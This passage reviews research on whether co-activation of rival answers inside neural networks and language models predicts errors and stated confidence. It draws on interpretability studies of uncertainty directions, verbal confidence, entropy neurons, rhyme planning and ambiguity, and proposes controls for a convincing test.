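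Some of the separation comes from the method itself, which makes the directions perpendicular. To check whether the model makes similar distinctions itself, Braun and colleagues wrote 12 pairs of prompts for each category without using words for doubt. In both prompts of one pair, a ledger gives an account's opening balance as 4,200 pounds, but an audited statement gives 3,900 pounds in one prompt and 4,200 in the other. They averaged the differences in activation between each pair's prompts and translated the result into words.

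In Qwen3.5, the average difference for conflicting evidence matched "controversial" and "contentious" more closely than almost all the others of the roughly 248,000 tokens. The difference for ambiguity matched "ambiguous", and the difference for incomplete information matched phrases such as "unable to". But the cosine similarities between the three differences ranged from 0.51 to 0.65, so the model's representations of these problems overlap considerably.

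A reading for conflicting evidence shows that a pattern resembles the model's concept of disagreement, but not that the model holds both 3,900 and 4,200 as candidate balances. Like the probes for contradicting prompts, it may detect conflict as a topic.

To get a single score, Braun and colleagues combined the four readings at the point where the model finishes reasoning and multiplied the result by the average entropy of the output during reasoning. They tested the score on four sets of questions about mathematics, science and general knowledge. Wrong answers tended to follow longer reasoning, so length alone had an average AUROC of 0.69. To remove most of this effect, they also calculated the AUROC within groups of answers of similar length.

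| Score, with length controlled | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answer | 0.521 | 0.527 | 0.523 |
| Average entropy | 0.661 | 0.689 | 0.626 |
| Four readings combined | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| Readings × entropy | 0.684 | 0.710 | 0.683 |

The product of the hidden readings and entropy ranked errors better than entropy alone in all three models, by 2 to 6 points. The readings therefore added information to a measure of output uncertainty. The Feature Rivalry study lacks this kind of test. Without the control for length, multiplying by entropy made the readings less useful in Magistral 1.1, where the AUROC fell from 0.685 to 0.657.

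These AUROCs don't show that conflict predicts errors, because the score combines all four categories. The calculation also discards the overall strength of the readings and keeps only their relative sizes. Braun and colleagues could test conflict more directly by measuring how well the reading for conflicting evidence alone predicts errors on questions where the sources disagree.

They also added each of the four directions to Qwen3.5's hidden patterns while it processed a question. In their examples, this made the model's responses hesitant or less confident, even on simple questions. This is causal evidence that the directions affect how the model responds, but a few examples from one model don't show how often this happens. Making a model express doubt also doesn't show that two answers were competing beforehand.

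## How conflict relates to a network's confidence

Two answers can compete strongly inside a network while its confidence stays high. Whether conflict should lower confidence depends on which activity produces the confidence.

### First-order and second-order confidence

In a *first-order* account, a single signal determines both the answer and the confidence in it. Softmax confidence works this way. The scores that make 4 the answer for our nearly closed digit also give 4 a probability of 0.55, and a higher score for 9 would lower that probability. Competing answers with close scores should therefore reduce confidence.

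In a *second-order* account, confidence in an answer depends on a signal partly separate from the one that produced the answer. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, modelled first-order and second-order accounts for a choice between two options. In their first-order model, the same noisy sample of evidence determines the choice and the confidence. Confidence in this model can't fall below 0.5, because evidence that made the other option more probable would also have changed the choice.

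The second-order model uses one sample for the choice and another for the confidence, and it treats the choice as further evidence. Suppose the part of a network that chooses between 4 and 9 is right 84% of the time, and it chooses 4. The choice alone favours 4 by about 5.3 to 1. If an independent second sample favours 9 by 20 to 1, the combined odds favour 9 by about 3.8 to 1, and confidence in the answer 4 is only 0.21. A network can therefore make a clear choice and still detect that it is probably wrong.

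The decision and confidence samples don't have to be independent. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, error detection worked best when the confidence sample contained little noise, and it disappeared as the two samples became identical. They also describe a *postdecisional* model, in which new evidence arrives after the choice and adds to the earlier evidence. Yeung and colleagues' flanker network is closest to this model, since it detects errors by continuing to process the letters.

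Fleming and Daw describe the disagreement between the two samples as a kind of conflict. This differs from co-activation of rival answers, because each sample could clearly favour one option.

In experiments, confidence often rises with the strength of the evidence on correct trials and falls with it on errors. All three models produce this pattern, even though it looks like error detection. A better test is whether making a choice affects confidence, because only the second-order model predicts that it does. Fleming and Daw cite an experiment in which people judged whether a word solved an anagram. Participants' confidence separated right from wrong answers better when they rated it after choosing than before.

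### Why confidence can stay high despite a strong rival

Even first-order confidence doesn't always fall as conflict rises. People often show a *positive-evidence bias*, where their confidence depends more on support for the option they chose than on support for the one they rejected. In *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces*, Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming (2026) argue that this bias can be rational if people consider more options than the experimenter assumes.

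With only two options, softmax confidence depends only on the gap between their scores. If the digit 4 scores 2 points higher than the digit 9, confidence in 4 is 0.88 whether the scores are 2 and 0 or 6 and 4. That confidence changes if the other eight digits are also possible. In the table, each of those eight has a score of 0, and the energy for 4 and 9 uses a weight of −1.

| Scores for 4 and 9 | Energy | Confidence, two options | Confidence, ten options |
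|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| (4, 2) | 8 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| (6, 4) | 24 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

With ten options, conflict and confidence rise together when the scores for both 4 and 9 increase, because the other digits lose probability and most of what they lose goes to 4. If the score for 4 stays at 6, however, confidence falls as the score for 9 rises, from 0.98 when that score is 0 to 0.87 when it is 4.

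To measure the bias, Kozyra and colleagues compare how much confidence changes after a small change in the winner's score and after the same change in a rival's score. When the scores go straight into the softmax, the ratio of these effects is

ratio = 1 + Σ e^(xⱼ − xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the rival's score and the sum runs over the scores xⱼ of all the other unchosen options. The bias is the logarithm of this ratio. With two options there is nothing to sum, so the ratio is 1 and the bias is 0. With ten options, the ratio is 9 for the scores (2, 0) but only 1.15 for (6, 4). The bias is therefore large when the rival is weak, and almost disappears when one rival is far ahead of the rest.

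Kozyra and colleagues simulated an observer choosing between two options while also considering others. The extra options didn't affect accuracy, but they made confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Testing the bias in trained networks

In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023) trained image networks that reproduced several differences between people's confidence and their decisions, including the positive-evidence bias. They attributed these differences to the statistics of the images. Kozyra and colleagues adapted the networks to test whether the number of options matters. Each network has an image encoder and two output parts, one that identifies the digit and one that estimates the chance that the answer is right.

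In one study, researchers trained networks on between two and ten digits, then compared strong digits in heavy noise with weaker digits in lighter noise. They adjusted the contrast until accuracy was 55% for both kinds of image. The networks were more confident about the strong digits, and this difference grew with the number of digits they had learned (p = 0.005).

The networks' tasks weren't equally hard, since an accuracy of 55% is close to guessing for two digits but far above it for ten. In a follow-up, Kozyra and colleagues used accuracies between 55% and 75% and varied the parts of the network separately. With an encoder trained on all ten digits, average confidence was 0.62 for strong digits and 0.59 for weak ones, and the difference grew with the number of digits the output parts handled. When the output parts handled only two digits, the averages were 0.72 for strong digits and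 0.70 for weak ones.

The theory predicts no bias with two digits, but a difference remained. The number of options may strengthen the bias, but it can't be the only cause. The experiments also varied the evidence in the image without measuring how active the rival digits were inside the network, so they don't show that strong internal conflict accompanied the high confidence.

Researchers also disagree about how well positive evidence explains human confidence. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* (2024) argues that supporters have compared their model with too few alternatives. In broader comparisons, their model usually ranks below models in which extra noise affects confidence, or in which confidence also depends on how visible the stimulus is. *Paradoxical evidence weighting in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination*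 (2023) found that two rational models reproduce the bias, but neither these nor two other models explained why people were more confident that a bright stimulus was present when another stimulus was unusually dark.

Tasks with three options test rivalry more directly. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 in one case, and 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275 in another. The winner is more probable in the first case, but it leads the runner-up by only 0.05, compared with 0.175 in the second. Li and Ma (2020), in *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*, found that people's confidence followed this lead more closely than the winner's probability. Experiments with two options can't separate these explanations, because the winner's probability determines its lead.

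*A novel behavioral paradigm reveals the nature of confidence computation* (2024) compares both explanations with the positive-evidence account, which predicts low confidence whenever support for the chosen option is weak. A positive-evidence bias can coexist with Li and Ma's result, though the two seem to conflict. In the example with ten digits, 4's probability lead over 9 grows from 0.39 to 0.75 as their scores rise from 2 and 0 to 6 and 4, so confidence based on that lead would also rise when both candidates get stronger.

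### Where language models compute stated confidence

A language model can state its confidence in words or as a number. This *verbal confidence* may differ from the probability the model gave its answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B computes verbal confidence, mainly on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question and the model's own answer, followed by a line break and a request to choose a confidence category.

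Each token can receive information only from earlier tokens, so activity at the line break can't depend on the request that follows. If changing that activity changes the stated confidence in a specific direction, the model has begun to evaluate its answer before the request.

Kumaran and colleagues tested this by steering: they extracted a direction that separated high from low confidence and added it to the hidden pattern. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon just before the model gave its rating had the strongest effect in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token immediately after the line break had no effect.

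Next, they replaced the activity of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which reduced confidence to the lowest category. Restoring the original pattern at the line break recovered part of the confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered almost none. When they swapped line-break patterns between questions, a pattern from a low-confidence question lowered confidence in another answer, and one from a high-confidence question raised it. These shifts were larger than those caused by swaps between questions with similar confidence.

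The researchers blocked attention between positions to find out how the information reached the rating. With a short prompt, blocking attention from the final colon to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% in a control. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. With a longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break had no clear effect, perhaps because the information could travel through the many tokens in between.

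The results support a second-order account. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10% of the variation in verbal confidence, while activity at the line break explained 38%. Steering activity at the position that produces the answer's first token didn't change confidence. But verbal confidence had a lower AUROC for identifying correct answers (0.71) than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens (0.75).

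The main pattern also appeared with numeric ratings, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B. In the reasoning model Magistral, disrupting only the line break had little effect, apparently because the model's written reasoning contained the same information.

None of these experiments measured competition between answers. The activity at the line break might reflect competition between Paris and Rome, or only how well the answer fits the question.

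### Detecting and correcting errors

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same activity helps a model notice mistakes. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, then judged whether each answer was correct and tried again. Its first answers were correct 75.5% of the time. It accepted 98% of the correct answers but also 68% of the wrong ones, so about 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong. Accuracy rose to 79.2% on the second attempt.

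Some researchers argue that a first-order system couldn't detect the model's errors, because the model always chose the most probable next token and first-order confidence would therefore be highest for the answer it gave. This argument is weaker for open questions than for questions with two possible answers. If the best answer to an open question has a probability of 0.3, first-order confidence can still indicate that the answer is probably wrong, even though no other answer is more probable.

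Choosing the most probable token each time doesn't guarantee the most probable answer. Suppose the first token is "New" with a probability of 0.6 or "Boston" with 0.4, and after "New", "York" is only slightly more likely than "Orleans". The model answers "New York", which has a probability of about 0.3, although "Boston" has 0.4.

The wrong answers provide better evidence. Token probabilities didn't predict which errors the model would reject (AUROC 0.48), but the confidence it had stated earlier did (0.74). Simple probes trained on the model's activity at line breaks reached AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the analysis.

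Patching experiments supported a causal role for the line-break pattern. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the activity of the answer's tokens with averages, the model almost completely lost its ability to separate right from wrong answers (d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09). Restoring the line-break pattern at layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89. Removing only that pattern had no effect, probably because the answer's last token carries much of the same information. In the middle layers, removing both patterns did more damage than removing the last token's pattern alone.

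The line-break activity also partly predicted whether a correction would succeed. The model changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. Verbal confidence barely predicted which new answers were right (AUROC 0.52), while a probe of that activity did slightly better (0.61). For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe reached 0.77, compared with 0.57 for a combination of the model's outputs.

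Kumaran and colleagues suggest that evaluating the first answer can make another answer the most probable inside the model. This would be a case of rivalry, but they didn't measure the second answer's activity. The probe might instead detect questions on which second attempts usually succeed. Difficulty alone is an unlikely explanation, because the probe still helped after they accounted for how reliably the model could answer each question. Researchers could test for rivalry directly by looking for the second answer at the line break, before the model writes that answer.

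### Features that produce doubt

A model may also be overconfident because its uncertainty signal is too weak. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested Qwen3-4B on short logical stories. In one, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, but not in the white one. The correct answer is that the pencil *might* be in the blue box. If the story also rules out the red box, the correct answer is that the pencil *is* in the blue box.

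On 300 stories with an uncertain answer, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

To find the cause, the researchers used *transcoders*, networks that imitate a layer's processing with a long list of features. They looked for features that were more active in one kind of story and pushed the next word towards certainty or doubt. A broad group of features shared by both kinds of story produced certainty, while a small, separate group produced doubt. When the doubt group was too weak, the model defaulted to certainty.

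Multiplying the activity of the 20 strongest doubt features by 2.5 corrected 32 of 34 overconfident answers given in words. Suppressing the same features in correctly uncertain answers reduced accuracy from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the 20 strongest certainty features had no effect on certain answers, and changing random features made no difference in either kind of story.

Tripling the doubt features changed 30 of 82 overconfident answers to "I don't know" but lowered only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings below 5. For those ratings, the model already gave 5 an average probability of 0.95. Mazzaccara and colleagues boosted the features only on errors, so these results don't show how often the same boost would make the model too hesitant when its answer is justified.

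Mazzaccara and colleagues' stories would be well suited to measuring rivalry between representations, because the pencil could be in either the red or the blue box. But they looked for features that produce doubtful wording, not for representations of the two boxes. The model might represent both locations at once and still say "is", or it might represent only one. The findings also come from one small model answering without written reasoning.

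### Neurons that change entropy but rarely the answer

A model can also change the probability of its answer after the candidates have competed. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied *entropy neurons* in the last layer. These neurons add activity to the residual stream in directions that have almost no direct effect on any token's score, which makes the whole activation pattern larger. Just before the output, the model rescales this pattern to a standard size, so the part that determines the scores shrinks.

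Suppose this part has length 3 and an entropy neuron adds activity of length 4 at a right angle. The total length is now 5, so rescaling shrinks the original part to three-fifths of the size it would have had without the neuron. Scores of 5 for Paris and 2 for Rome become 3 and 1.2. The probability of Paris falls from 0.95 to 0.86, but Paris remains the more likely answer.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism in GPT-2 Small by setting individual neurons to their average activity and measuring how the model's prediction error changed. They then repeated the test with the rescaling held fixed, which removed much of the effect of six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. In LLaMA2 7B, changing entropy neurons altered the spread of the output probabilities but had little effect on the top token. They also found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2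 and Gemma 2B.

One of these neurons limits confidence when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the same 100 tokens twice, which made it much more confident the second time. When they capped the neuron's activity at its average from the first copy, entropy fell by up to 70%. In ordinary text, the neuron made correct predictions slightly less confident and reduced the penalty for confident mistakes. Its activity fell when they disabled the attention heads that detect repetition, so repetition can activate it without close competition between answers.

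Entropy can therefore change even if the candidates keep the same order and relative scores. To find out whether a rival has become stronger, a researcher needs to compare the candidates' activity before the final rescaling. Stolfo and colleagues measured token probabilities rather than the confidence a model states, so they did not test whether the neurons affect verbal confidence.

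## Co-activation without error, and error without co-activation

Conflict and error can occur together or separately, and the table gives a documented case of each combination. The cases come from different networks and different measures, so "several" and "one" apply only within each study. Four cases also can't show how common each combination is.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
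| **Several candidates active** | A language model lists three cities and supports all three at every step | A network in the flanker task responds too early, and both response units are then active |
| **One candidate dominant** | A fine-tuned language model favours the final answer from its first reasoning step | An image network labels meaningless speckle as a digit with 98.5% confidence |

A conflict alarm can detect errors like the hasty ones in the flanker network. The other three combinations of co-activation and error limit what such an alarm can do.

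### Questions with several right answers

Suppose we ask a language model for three Chinese cities and it answers Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) had two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, produce lists like this of cities, songs and films. They kept only the lists in which all three answers were right, and treated the first token of each answer as a candidate. They then applied the logit lens to what each layer adds to the residual stream just before each answer.

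From the middle layers onwards, the part of each layer that processes each token separately raised the scores of all three answers, including any the model had already given. In the late layers, attention lowered the scores of the answers already given. Blocking attention to those answers also weakened the support for new ones, so recalling one city seems to help the model recall another.

The three cities are compatible as answers to the question, but the model can write only one at a time. Once it has written Beijing, repeating it would be a mistake, so at the second step the model activates one wrong candidate alongside two right ones. Its later layers then remove the wrong one. A conflict score taken from the middle layers could be high even though the final list is correct.

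Yan and Jia analyzed only correct lists, so their results can't show how incorrect lists differ. They excluded at least 85% of the lists of songs and films, partly because they matched titles strictly. Incorrect lists might have shown more co-activation, less, or the same amount.

### Rhymes prepared in advance

A line of poetry can also have several acceptable endings. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment on the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for possible rhyme words became active at the line break, before the model began writing the next line. After a line ending in "grab it", for example, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active.

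The researchers found these candidates with a sparse network similar to the transcoders described earlier. Only one candidate can end the line, but either would rhyme, so neither is an error. When they added the feature for a different word at the line break, the model used that word in 70% of 25 poems. The prepared words therefore influenced what the model wrote.

In other models, a rhyme can be detectable at the line break without having any effect there. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could decode the coming rhyme there in three families of models, but patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. Jacopin first reported that two small models reproduced the Anthropic result, then corrected this in July 2026. Steering worked at the last token of the prompt, but the line break had no causal role. In one example, steering at the last token raised the probability of "around" from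 about 5 in 100 million to 0.457.

*What's the plan?* reports that steering can change the upcoming rhyme in many models. But changing the last word is easier than changing the line that leads up to it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), steering often gave the larger Qwen-3 models a new rhyme, but the words before it were no better suited to that rhyme than the original ones.

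### Searching several paths at once

Keeping several candidates active can also be a good way to solve a problem. In a *continuous chain of thought*, a language model feeds its last hidden activation pattern back in as the next input, without first choosing a word. That pattern could represent several possible next steps.

Suppose every dax is a wug and a zug, every wug is a blicket, and Rex is a dax. To decide whether Rex is a blicket, a model can move from dax to wug or to zug, but only wug leads to the answer. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) treats each category as a point in a graph and measures how closely each continuous thought matches the model's direction for each point. Points reachable by that step of the search matched better than distant ones, and the most recently reached points matched best.

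Rex is both a wug and a zug, so these candidates are both true and compete only as routes to the answer. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analysed how training produces this kind of search and found that a model gives comparable weight to several routes when it is uncertain which is right. Co-activation accompanies uncertainty here, but it is part of how the model finds the right answer.

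This kind of search may be rare in practice. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) found signs of it only in small models trained from scratch. In a two-layer model, the correct next step had the highest probability, but other neighbouring steps kept a significant share. The model solved 94.5% of the puzzles with its continuous thoughts and 13.8% without them. But removing the thoughts removes all the intermediate work, so the drop doesn't show that activity for the wrong routes was useful.

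The fine-tuned models in the same study match the case in the table where one candidate dominates and the answer is right. GPT-2 favoured the final answer from the first continuous thought onwards, and solved 99.0% of the puzzles with or without the thoughts. Three other fine-tuned models lost at most 1 percentage point of accuracy without them. These models seem to find the answer while reading the question and then carry it forward. They might still have considered other candidates earlier than the researchers looked.

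Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tried to induce co-activation in ordinary models by feeding them blends of several tokens. In QwQ-32B, a blend produced almost the same hidden activations as its most probable token alone, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996. One token dominated most of the blends from the start. Where the probabilities were more evenly spread, the model was usually choosing between prepositions or punctuation marks, which has little to do with whether the final answer is right.

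Even with equal blends of tokens, entropy fell sharply in the last layers of the trained Pythia-1B model. Entropy stayed high in a version with random weights, and the drop developed gradually during training. Learning to predict the next token therefore seems to make the last layers settle on one candidate. If so, low conflict in those layers may be only weak evidence that the candidate is right.

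### When a divided representation is correct

In some tasks, the best representation includes more than one candidate even though only one can be correct. Suppose a bag holds one of two coins, chosen at random. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%. After one head and one tail, both coins are equally likely, so a network that represents them equally has made no error.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, found representations of this kind. They trained small transformers on sequences from artificial processes whose current state is hidden, like the identity of the coin. Because they had designed the processes, they could calculate the correct probability of each hidden state after any sequence. A linear map from the network's activations closely recovered these probabilities.

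This is the clearest case of harmless conflict because the candidates were mutually exclusive and fixed in advance. But a linear map can recover the probabilities even if the network has no separate pattern for each state, so the result doesn't prove that separate patterns were active together.

Conflict in such a network could still predict mistakes. When the two coins are equally likely, any guess about the next toss is right half the time. After three heads in a row, the probability that the coin is A is 0.98, and guessing heads is right about 79% of the time. The divided representation marks the tosses that are harder to predict, but it doesn't cause the wrong guesses. Removing one coin from the representation would only make the network overconfident.

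### Confident mistakes

Krotov and Hopfield produced mistakes without visible competition by starting from random noise instead of a digit. They gradually changed each image until the network's ten outputs reached their targets for a chosen digit, +1 for that digit and −1 for the other nine. At n = 2 the resulting images looked like meaningless speckle, but the network labelled them as digits with an average confidence of 98.5%.

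Krotov and Hopfield set the steepness of the softmax so that perfect outputs would give 98.5% confidence, because the networks were wrong on about 1.5% of test digits. More importantly, speckle could produce almost perfect outputs, with one unit fully on and nine fully off. If we treat negative activations as zero, as Yeung and colleagues did, the energy of this output layer is zero.

Networks with n = 20 and n = 30 gave the same images an average confidence of about 10%, meaning they spread the probability almost evenly over the ten digits. This may reflect a lack of evidence for any digit rather than competition among all ten.

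Altered digits can have the same effect as speckle. When Krotov and Hopfield kept changing a clean digit past the tie between the first and second choices, the network became certain of the second choice. At small n, the final image was less recognisable as a digit of the new class than at large n. These are small networks from 2017, but Capelli and colleagues found the same weakness in newer ones. Their hidden-layer score worked much better on such images than softmax confidence did, so low conflict at the output doesn't rule out warning signs earlier in the network.

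Mistakes without competition also occur on ordinary inputs. The memorised false sums in Du and colleagues' addition model are one example, at least in its last layer. A larger model that has learned a misconception may give the same wrong answer in every sample, so the entropy of its answers is zero. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Simhi and colleagues in which language models gave wrong answers with certainty even though they had learned the right ones.

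A misleading cue can cause an error when the evidence for the right answer is too weak to compete. Hanna and Ameisen asked Qwen-3 models to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an", as in "an accountant". Because "a" is much more common than "an" in English, it is the safer guess for a model that hasn't worked out the noun. The two smallest models always chose "a". When the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models made this mistake, they had far fewer features active for the coming noun than when they were right.

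Hanna and Ameisen then multiplied the activity of those features by five on the sentences the models had got wrong. The probability of "an" rose sharply where it was the right word, while boosting random features didn't help. These mistakes therefore came at least partly from too little activity for the right answer. Strengthening that activity would probably increase conflict while reducing errors.

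A weak candidate can also disappear partway through the network. Jacopin found that rhyme words appeared in layers 11 to 14 of Llama 3.2 1B but were gone by the last layer, and the model rhymed unreliably. A study could class such a mistake as one with or without co-activation, depending on which layer it measured.

### Ambiguous questions

An ambiguous question can make a model uncertain without making its answer wrong. "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two acceptable answers: 256 in total, or 21 before the difficulty stops increasing. In a June 2026 study by Staliūnaitė and colleagues, an error predictor relied on how much the model's sampled answers varied in meaning. It gave the model's acceptable answer to this question a 73.8% chance of being wrong.

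Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested six measures of output uncertainty with five language models on three sets of questions. The error rate rose clearly with uncertainty for questions with little ambiguity, but changed much less for highly ambiguous ones. They therefore trained a separate model to predict whether a question was ambiguous, and used its prediction to adjust the estimated chance of error.

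They scored the results with the *prediction rejection ratio*, which is 0 if a measure ranks errors no better than chance and 1 if it ranks them perfectly. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B on two collections of factual questions, AmbigQA and TriviaQA. *Semantic entropy* measures how far the sampled answers differ in meaning, and *mutual information* measures how much earlier answers in the prompt change later ones.

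| Measure and questions | Alone | With predicted ambiguity | With ambiguity labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.471 |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.673 |
| Mutual information, TriviaQA | 0.204 | 0.568 | 0.196 |

Predicted ambiguity improved all three results, but it may not have worked only by identifying ambiguity, since the actual labels did not help mutual information. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a continuous prediction contains more information than a yes-or-no label. The predictor may also have learned to recognise likely errors directly.

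The TriviaQA labels are doubtful because a language model assigned them. Staliūnaitė and colleagues report that about 16% of the questions are ambiguous, but their accuracies for ambiguous, unambiguous and all questions imply that nearly half are.

Ambiguity also affected accuracy differently across the collections. Qwen3-14B answered 50% of ambiguous and 55% of unambiguous questions correctly in AmbigQA, and 68% and 76% in TriviaQA. In the third collection, NCQA, it answered every ambiguous question correctly but only 56% of the unambiguous ones. NCQA has yes-or-no questions, and the scoring accepted either answer when the evidence conflicted, so a model couldn't get an ambiguous question wrong.

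The study measured uncertainty at the output, not co-activation, but a conflict score would have the same problem if the two acceptable answers about Pac-Man were active together. A test that mixes ambiguous and clear questions could understate how well conflict predicts errors on the clear ones. If the scoring accepts only one answer to each ambiguous question, the test could instead overstate how well conflict predicts error.

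### Controls for a convincing test

For a convincing test, the researcher needs to choose mutually exclusive candidates in advance, such as Paris and Rome for the location of the Eiffel Tower. The researcher also needs to confirm that the scoring accepts only one of them, and measure both on clear cases to allow for interference from overlapping directions. Yan and Jia chose candidates from the model's own answers, which is reasonable for studying recall but leaves out any competing answer that the model never wrote.

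The right and wrong answers should come from similarly difficult cases. Otherwise conflict may only distinguish hard questions from easy ones, or ambiguous questions from clear ones. For images, a researcher could make many copies of one digit, each with different random noise of the same strength, then compare the copies the network labels correctly with those it mislabels. For language models, the questions should have similar subjects, lengths and levels of ambiguity.

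The test also needs a comparison with output confidence on held-out cases, because simple confidence is hard to beat here too. For Qwen3-14B, the probability of the most likely sampled answer ranked errors better than semantic entropy did, with a prediction rejection ratio of 0.483 against 0.421 on AmbigQA and 0.738 against 0.641 on TriviaQA. As with image classifiers, the comparison should be between right and wrong answers with the same confidence. The positive-evidence bias can keep that confidence high even when there is a strong rival.

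To show that conflict causes errors, researchers need to change only one rival at a time. The rhyme experiments usually changed two. Hanna and Ameisen weakened the original rhyme while strengthening a new one, and Jacopin did the same with single words. On one of Jacopin's prompts, adding the new word without suppressing the old ones had only a thirteenth of the effect that doing both had on a key attention head. Changing both shows that the candidates affect the output, but not how much of the change comes from removing a rival and how much from supporting its replacement.

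The researcher would therefore check that the 4 feature's activity stays the same when turning down the 9 feature in a misread 4. A control with unrelated features also matters, because Hanna and Ameisen found that switching off even random features sometimes harmed performance. When they held all other features fixed while changing the ones under study, the effect was considerably weaker. A similar comparison for the misread 4 would help show whether the 9 feature changes the answer directly or through other features in later layers.
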